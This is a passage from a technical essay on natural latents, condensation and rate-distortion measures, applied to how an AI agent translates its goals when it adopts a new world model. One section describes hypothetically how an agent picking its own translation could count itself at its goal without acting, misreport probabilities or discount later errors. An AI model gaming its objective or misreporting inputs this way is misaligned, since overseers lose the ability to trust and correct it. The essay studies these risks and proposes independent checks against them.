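Alice and Bob have to make the same predictions only about $X_1$ and $X_2$. An agent often adopts a new model because its predictions are different, but the old and new models can still agree about these variables. For example, classical and quantum physics can agree about the temperature of a warm room and disagree about much else. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that scientists who want their concepts to survive a change of theory should look for natural latents in parts of the world that the current theory already predicts correctly.

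Two agents can make close predictions and still have very different natural latents. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) describes a channel that carries a million random bits. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the two are unrelated. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, so the divergence between their predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction. The first agent's natural latent is the entire million-bit message and the second agent's is empty, though both latents meet the conditions to within about a billionth of a bit.

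Some commenters don't see this as a flaw. One argues that a short report of a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up a whole system, so small updates should sometimes change concepts drastically. The same commenter suggests that a realistic agent would keep the two hypotheses separate, each with its own concepts, instead of deriving one set from the mixture.

Wentworth and Lorell also offer a partial fix, which constructs a different natural latent for each agent by redrawing every variable at random from its probabilities given the others. The contents of the two new latents still differ by about a million bits, but the agents agree to within about 100 bits on what each value implies about the channel. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for this construction, but they call the bound mediocre because it grows with the number of variables. One of the authors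 confirms in a forum discussion of *Natural Latents* that the 2025 result still has no version for approximate agreement.

### Choosing the parts

The theory also assumes that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same parts. Erik and colleagues show how much this matters with an example of two particles that are always on the same side of a point. Each particle's position reveals the side, so that information is redundant. But we can also describe the same system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Then only the centre of mass reveals the side, so that information is no longer redundant. Erik and colleagues know of no good theory for finding the right variables.

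In the greenhouse, information about a week-long leak in one corner is redundant between today and tomorrow, but not between the two halves of the building. Even a harmless regrouping of the parts changes the error bound one can prove. Wentworth and Lorell get a poor bound for the bias of a die when they treat 1,000 rolls as separate parts, and expect a much better one if they compare the first 500 with the last 500. The choice of parts works much like the choice of $Y$ in the information bottleneck.

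The agent's own actions can undo redundancy too. Two thermometers in the same room normally agree, but not if the agent holds a flame to one. Wentworth's early essay includes a stricter condition for planning, under which a summary must also predict the effects of interventions. The 2025 theorem uses a single fixed distribution, so it doesn't cover an agent that changes how the observations are related.

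### Concepts that are nearly natural

An exact natural latent exists only if an exact constraint links the two parts and they are otherwise independent. *Two classical answers to what do two variables share* (June 2026) connects this to two older measures of common information. Péter Gács and János Körner measured the most information that can be recovered exactly from each part alone, and Aaron Wyner measured the least that a mediator must contain. An exact natural latent requires these two amounts to be equal, which they aren't for most distributions.

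*Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (July 2026) describes two people watching the same room through different cameras, and notes that 1% noise destroys an exact natural latent. Suppose each camera records one bit, heads or tails with equal probability, and the two recordings differ 1% of the time. Their mutual information is 0.92 bits. Gács and Körner's measure of common information is zero, because neither recording determines anything about the other with certainty, while Wyner's is 0.99 bits.

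Allowing approximation solves the problem in this case. The first camera's bit mediates exactly, and the second camera leaves only 0.081 bits of uncertainty about it. If the recordings differ 11% of the time, that uncertainty rises to half a bit. An empty latent would then leave half a bit of shared information unexplained, so neither choice works well for a concept that contains only one bit.

Theorems about latent variables with some randomness have been harder to prove. Wentworth and Lorell, introducing *Natural Latents* on the Alignment Forum, call their previous paper mediocre, mainly because it used random latents, which have weaker guarantees. It would help if every random natural latent had a deterministic counterpart that was nearly as good. In 2025 they published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, whose main result would have been a step towards this, but Jeremy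 Gillen and Alfred Harwood soon showed that the theorem was false. Lorell (2025) proved a replacement that measures error with the Jensen-Shannon divergence instead of the Kullback-Leibler divergence. A later update in *Alfred Harwood's Shortform* describes continuing attempts to prove the full result. The deterministic theorem above is unaffected because its proof doesn't use resampling.

How many human concepts are nearly natural is an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell argue that small children must already have identified most of the things a word could mean, because they can learn it from a handful of examples. They also cite similarities between the internal representations of different neural networks. Erik and colleagues consider the evidence from neural networks mixed, citing experiments in which networks with the same architecture, trained on the same data in the same order,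 learned different representations. In 2023 they found no theorem showing that different minds will learn the same concepts, or that the shared concepts will be clearly separate. One of them later wrote that the criticisms still stood.

### Facts recorded in one place

Redundancy can exclude what the agent most needs to know. Suppose the weather is the same throughout the greenhouse, but a leak shows up in only one half. The weather is then an exact natural latent for the two halves. Leaving out the leak adds no error to either condition, whereas it counts as a loss of 0.081 bits if we measure lost information.

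A defender could reply that serious leaks leave traces elsewhere, such as dead plants and a higher water bill, and that these traces carry redundant information about the leak. This helps if the traces appear in time and someone chooses parts that include them. But a commenter on the 2025 paper observes that people often care about things that typical sensors don't determine. Wentworth's example of a name on a spacecraft's plaque is an extreme case.

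Sam Eisenstat's related theory, condensation, does keep facts that appear in only one place. Demski (2025) explains it in *Condensation* using the example of an information desk. Visitors ask one or more questions from a known list, and each notebook behind the desk has tags for the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is to keep the total text fetched small for every combination of questions. Material that several answers share belongs in a common notebook, and a fact that matters to only one answer gets its own notebook.

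Suppose the questions about the greenhouse are "What is the state of the north half?" and "What is the state of the south half?", and any leak is in the north. The best arrangement has a 2-bit notebook on the weather, tagged with both questions, and a 0.081-bit notebook on the leak, tagged only with the first. The clerk then never fetches more than the answers require. Moving the leak into the shared notebook would add 0.081 bits to every answer about the south half. Repeating the weather in separate notebooks would raise the number of bits fetched to answer both questions from 2.081 to 4.081.

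Eisenstat proves that any two nearly perfect arrangements for the same questions must approximately correspond. *Elementary Condensation* (April 2026) summarises this as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts a set of data contains. Demski notes that a nearly perfect arrangement doesn't always exist and that the theory ignores the work of computing an answer from the notebooks. He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial. If only the effort of fetching mattered and clerks could choose notebooks more freely, they could keep a separate compressed answer to each question, and the shared concepts would disappear.

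Condensation doesn't settle what a bridge should do when the old model is too small. Four old states can't hold both the weather notebook and the leak notebook, and the theory gives no reason to keep the smaller notebook. The arrangement also depends on the list of questions, which Demski interprets as the questions that interest us, so if nobody asks about leaks, none of the notebooks needs to include them.

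## Who has the standing to set the measure

Natural latents and condensation reduce the need for a distortion measure, but someone still has to divide the world into parts or list the questions. In rate-distortion theory, the user has always made such choices. *Coding Theorems for a Discrete Source With a Fidelity Criterion* (Shannon, 1959) starts from a matrix of non-negative numbers $d_{ij}$, each the "cost" of reproducing letter $i$ as letter $j$. The user also chooses the tolerable level of distortion for each case. For the corridor, the matrix has 20 entries, one for each pair of a new place and an old one, and the mathematics works equally well with entries chosen at random.

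A telephone engineer can set the distortion measure by asking listeners which noises bother them. In an ontological crisis, the people or programs one would ask may have only the old concepts, which may not cover the states whose distortion they are supposed to rate.

### What the scientist supplies

State space compression, the framework that Wolpert and colleagues proposed in 2015, is the fullest statement of the view that the measure has to come from outside. It is meant for a scientist who wants to replace a detailed simulation with one that needs less computation, and it separates what the scientist must supply from what an optimiser can find. The table uses their example of a flock of $N$ birds.

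| Ingredient | Source | In the flock |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed states and their dynamics | Supplied | The positions and velocities of all the birds, $6N$ numbers, and a rule for how each bird responds to the others |
| Observable of interest | Supplied | The flock's centre of mass |
| Accuracy function | Supplied | The distance between the predicted centre and the real one |
| Weights over future times | Supplied | How much an error at each future moment counts |
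| Compression | Optimised | A summary of the flock in 15 numbers |
| Coarse dynamics | Optimised | A rule for updating the summary |
| Prediction map | Optimised | A rule for reading the centre of mass off the summary |

The 15 numbers are the position of the centre, the flock's total momentum and an ellipsoid fitted to its shape. For a thousand birds they would replace 6,000 numbers, though whether they are enough depends on how the birds interact. The optimiser minimises a weighted sum of prediction errors and the amount of computation, and the scientist also chooses the weights and how to measure computation.

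Wolpert and colleagues object that earlier definitions of a good compression ignore what it is for. Some accept any coarse description whose dynamics are Markovian, meaning that the next coarse state depends only on the current one. A map that sends every detailed state to the same constant passes, because a constant never changes. Another published test measures how much the detailed state would improve a forecast of the coarse future for someone who already knows the coarse present. A map that ignores the detailed state and produces random noise gets a perfect score, because knowing the detailed state wouldn't improve the forecast at all. A bridge that sends all five places in the corridor to old place 1 would pass both tests.

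Naming an observable, such as a flock's location, usually rules out maps that output only a constant or noise, since neither output carries information about it. A constant can still be the right answer if the detailed state is fresh noise at every moment, because no description then predicts anything and the framework selects the one that takes the fewest bits.

Wolpert and colleagues consider mutual information as one candidate measure. Suppose a system stays forever in one of two equally likely states, while the coarse model swaps its two labels at every step. At each moment the label reveals the state, so the mutual information is one bit, but no single way of reading the labels works at all times. Wolpert and colleagues therefore average the joint probabilities over time before computing the information, which lowers the score to zero if even and odd steps have equal weight. The measure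 still has a flaw, because a permanent swap would score a full bit. That is harmless when the optimiser also chooses how to read the labels, but it matters for bridges, whose labels already have utilities attached.

When nobody has named an observable, they suggest using the whole detailed state. If nobody has chosen an accuracy function either, they fall back on measures such as mutual information. They also advise trying several accuracy measures, because each may show something different about what drives the system. The defaults lead back to predictive distortion, which favors common details over rare, high-stakes ones.

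The framework needs a rule for computing the observable from each detailed state. For a flock's centre of mass, the rule only requires knowing where the birds are. Utility is the natural observable for an agent with a goal to translate, but the agent has no rule for computing it from a detailed state until it has a bridge from the detailed model to the older one.

Libby, Grochow and colleagues (2016), in *A quantitative definition of organismality and its application to lichen*, apply the framework to the organism, a concept that biologists have struggled to define. They argue that what counts as an organism depends on the question. In a study of migration, the microbes in a person's body might count as part of the person, while in a study of disease, each might count as an organism. Their test case was a simulated lichen (a partnership of fungi and algae) with 12 types of entity. They looked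 for the units that best predict how common one type of alga and one type of fungus will be. The best units were mixtures that don't resemble organisms in any usual sense. Accuracy kept improving as the number of units rose from one to five, so accuracy alone gave no reason to stop adding units. When Libby and colleagues allowed only more traditional organisms, the best choice depended on conditions such as predation.

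Limiting the search in this way is a further choice, and it affects whether people can recognise the result. In an ontological crisis the limit comes from the old model, because every bridge has to end in one of its states.

### Observers who trade errors differently

People with the same purpose can still prefer different measures. Dennett argues in *Real Patterns* (1991) that a pattern in data is real if it allows a description shorter than a list of every data point. His example is a picture of 900 black and white dots that form five black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. Listing every dot takes 900 bits. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, listing just the exceptions takes about 725 bits. Reporting only the bars takes very few bits but gets 225 dots wrong.

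Dennett says that people sometimes want every dot of a picture, sometimes want to know how much noise there is but not where, and sometimes ignore the noise. In rate-distortion terms, these are three distortion measures for the same picture.

Dennett then imagines two people who bet on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones calls noise, so he makes fewer errors but works harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and Jones may get richer because he can place more bets. Dennett thinks there may be no ground for calling one right and the other wrong. The best trade-off depends on how quickly one can spot the pattern, how dangerous errors are and how much effort one can put in. Evolution and culture have mostly settled these questions for people in advance. Scientists also make such trade-offs, for example when they use Newton's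 mechanics instead of Einstein's for everyday calculations.

Dennett's hardest case concerns two interpretations, Brown's and Jones's, of a woman called Ella. Each gives a compact and reliable account of what she believes and wants, but only Brown's predicts that she will decide to kill herself. If she does, Jones can count it as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about what she would order for dinner. Dennett concludes that the choice of pattern would be "up to the observer".

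This is a plausible answer to which pattern is real, but it doesn't settle which one to use. The two interpretations are not equally good for someone responsible for Ella's safety, even if they have the same overall record. Jones's interpretation resembles the weather bridge, which predicts nearly everything except the leak.

The observer's freedom has limits. Dennett points out that nobody has become rich by betting on astrology's patterns, only by selling them, and that an interpretation fails if its defenders need ever more contrived excuses. The Santa Fe Institute reports that the philosopher Tyler Millhouse has since proposed a criterion for how real a pattern is likely to be. Such a criterion can exclude illusions, but it doesn't help an observer choose between the weather and the leak, because both are real.

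### Deciding which model is correct

Averaging distortion also requires probabilities, and the two models may give different ones. Armstrong (2021), in *Underlying model of an imperfect morphism*, represents this disagreement with a single parameter. An imperfect morphism is a relation between the situations of two models that doesn't fully respect their probabilities. Suppose that every situation with positive probability in one model has a counterpart with positive probability in the other. Armstrong proves that one can then construct an underlying model that both approximate. For any $\alpha$ from 0 to 1, one can choose it so that

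$$\text{error of the old model} = \alpha L, \qquad \text{error of the new model} = (1-\alpha) L.$$

$L$ is the smallest total error that the relation allows, where errors are sums of absolute differences in probability. Setting $\alpha = 0$ treats the old model as correct and the new one as an approximation, and $\alpha = 1$ does the reverse.

Suppose the old greenhouse model had included leaks and given them a probability of 1%, while the new one gives 3%. The probabilities of a leak and of no leak each differ by 0.02, so $L = 0.04$. The underlying probability of a leak is 1% at $\alpha = 0$, 2% at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 3% at $\alpha = 1$, and the weather bridge's mean squared utility error is 99, 196 and 291 respectively. The theorem holds for every $\alpha$, so someone has to choose one. An agent that adopted the new model because it predicts better has a good reason to choose $\alpha = 1$,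 but that reason applies only to probabilities, because the new model contains no utilities.

Armstrong suggests using $L$ to measure how severe an ontological crisis is in practice. $L$ is low if the models make similar predictions, but also if they differ only in unlikely situations. If one model gave a leak a probability of one in a million and the other three in a million, $L$ would be 0.000004, however much damage a leak did. $L$ also doesn't reflect how differently the two models describe the world, which Armstrong would measure separately.

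### Four candidates

A designer who sets the measure in advance knows what the goal was for and can decide before anyone has an interest in the result. De Blanc's plan to write the utility function once and translate it automatically assumes such a designer. But a distortion matrix needs an entry for every new state, and the designer doesn't know what the new states will be, so they can only write a rule for filling in the matrix later. A rule that compares weather forecasts would have seemed sensible to a greenhouse designer who had never heard of leaks, but it would let a map ignore leaks without penalty. If the new model replaces the designer's own concepts, the rule needs translating too. For example, a penalty for "harm to the crop" can't be applied until someone identifies the crop in the new model.

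At the time of the change, the agent has both models, so it can see which distinctions are new and work out what follows from them. But the change replaces the agent's own concepts, so it has no utilities for the new states. Meta-preferences could fill the gap, but they also have to come from somewhere. The agent may also benefit from the measure it picks, which makes it the least suitable candidate to decide alone.

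One can avoid appointing anyone to set the measure by using a predictive distortion based on the old model's predictions, with each old state keeping its old forecasts. This works well in ordinary situations, where the two models mostly agree, but badly where the old model was wrong, which is often why the agent replaced it. The infinite penalty for the middle of the corridor reflects how improbable the agent's readings there are under the old model, not whether the place matters.

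The people whose values are at stake have the best claim to decide which losses count, because they will bear those losses. Dennett asks how dangerous an error is, and the answer can differ from person to person. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (Takahashi, 2026) argues that people who follow the same events often disagree about what counts as a loss. One sees a safety risk, another a civil-rights issue and another an economic opportunity. Takahashi finds these differences useful because different people notice different errors, and wants AI systems to state what is lost in translating between world models instead of forcing agreement.

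But an old model with few states can't accommodate everyone. Four old states can record two yes-or-no features, such as whether there is a leak and whether the weather is type 3. If three people each care about a different feature, they may need eight states. When people's concepts are changing, their answers can also depend on who explains the new model to them and how, as with the community that learns its ancestors' ghosts don't exist.

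None of the four has everything the choice requires. State space compression suggests dividing the work. The people affected would say which losses matter, the agent would supply the new model and search for a map from it to the older one, and the designer would set the procedure and decide when the agent must stop and ask.

### An agent that gains from a lax measure

The corridor shows what an agent could gain by choosing its own bridge. Suppose it stands at the left end and may use any bridge with an average utility error of at most 0.2. If the five places are equally likely, that allows one place with the wrong utility. The agent can map both ends of the corridor to old place 4. It then counts as being at its goal already, and with a discount factor of 0.9 its long-run value rises from 6.56 to 10 without it moving. A limit of 0.8 would let it count every place as the goal.

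Whether an agent would want this depends on how it compares bridges. If it judges them by its present goal, it has a reason to refuse, because a later version of itself that is satisfied at the left end will never walk to the right end. But this reasoning requires it to already know that the new right end is the goal. If it compares bridges by expected translated utility, no bridge scores higher than the one that sends every place to old place 4.

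Fixing the measure in advance prevents the agent from rewriting the costs, but it can still influence the other inputs:

- If the agent supplies the probabilities, it can report that the left end occurs only 5% of the time. Counting that place as the goal then adds only 0.05 to the average error, although the agent will spend all its time there afterwards.
- If it sets the weights over future times, it can make later errors almost free. When each step counts half as much as the one before, everything from the eleventh step onwards has about 0.1% of the total weight.
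- If the rule assigns no cost to a new distinction, all ways of handling it score the same, and the agent can pick the one that suits it.

Limiting the error in each state would remove the benefit of misreporting probabilities. Solving the other two problems requires someone besides the agent to set the weights and look for distinctions that the rule misses. A measure that can't be changed also makes the designer's mistakes permanent. A revision procedure would help, but whoever controls it could loosen the measure.

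### Checks that don't depend on the chooser

Whoever chooses the measure can state it in full by giving the distortion assigned to every substitution, the source distribution, any weights over time, and either the limit on distortion or the weight $\beta$ placed on it. In the corridor, anyone could recompute the bridge from 20 distortion values, five probabilities and one value of $\beta$. A large model would need a program instead of a list. Others could run the program on cases they understand, but they would still depend on the agent's account of the new model.

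They can also report the whole rate-distortion curve instead of one point. In the corridor, a bridge chosen at $\beta = 3$ sends the agent to the right end, but at $\beta = 2$ the goal disappears. The curve shows how close that change is, which a single bridge can't. Wolpert and colleagues mention a similar option for their two costs, finding the Pareto front, the set of compressions that no alternative improves on in one respect without being worse in the other. But a curve covers only the measure that produced it. If the measure is lost information, the greenhouse curve is a straight line and doesn't show that leaks are special.

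Testing rival measures is therefore the most informative check. In the corridor, de Blanc's formula and the old model's forecasts send new place 2 to old place 2 and leave the middle place undecided. Long-run value sends these two places to old places 1 and 2, and utility alone accepts any worthless old place for either. But all four measures send the right end, and no other place, to old place 4, so the agent walks to the same spot whichever one the chooser prefers. (The ordinary information bottleneck can't take part in this test because it ignores the labels.)

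The greenhouse fails the test because the weather bridge ranks first under some of the earlier measures and last under others. The measures disagree because of the leak, so the chooser can ask the people affected whether leaks matter instead of asking them to approve a matrix. Agreement between measures is weaker evidence, because they could all miss a leak that the new model doesn't represent, and whoever selects the measures to compare can leave out one that would have disagreed.
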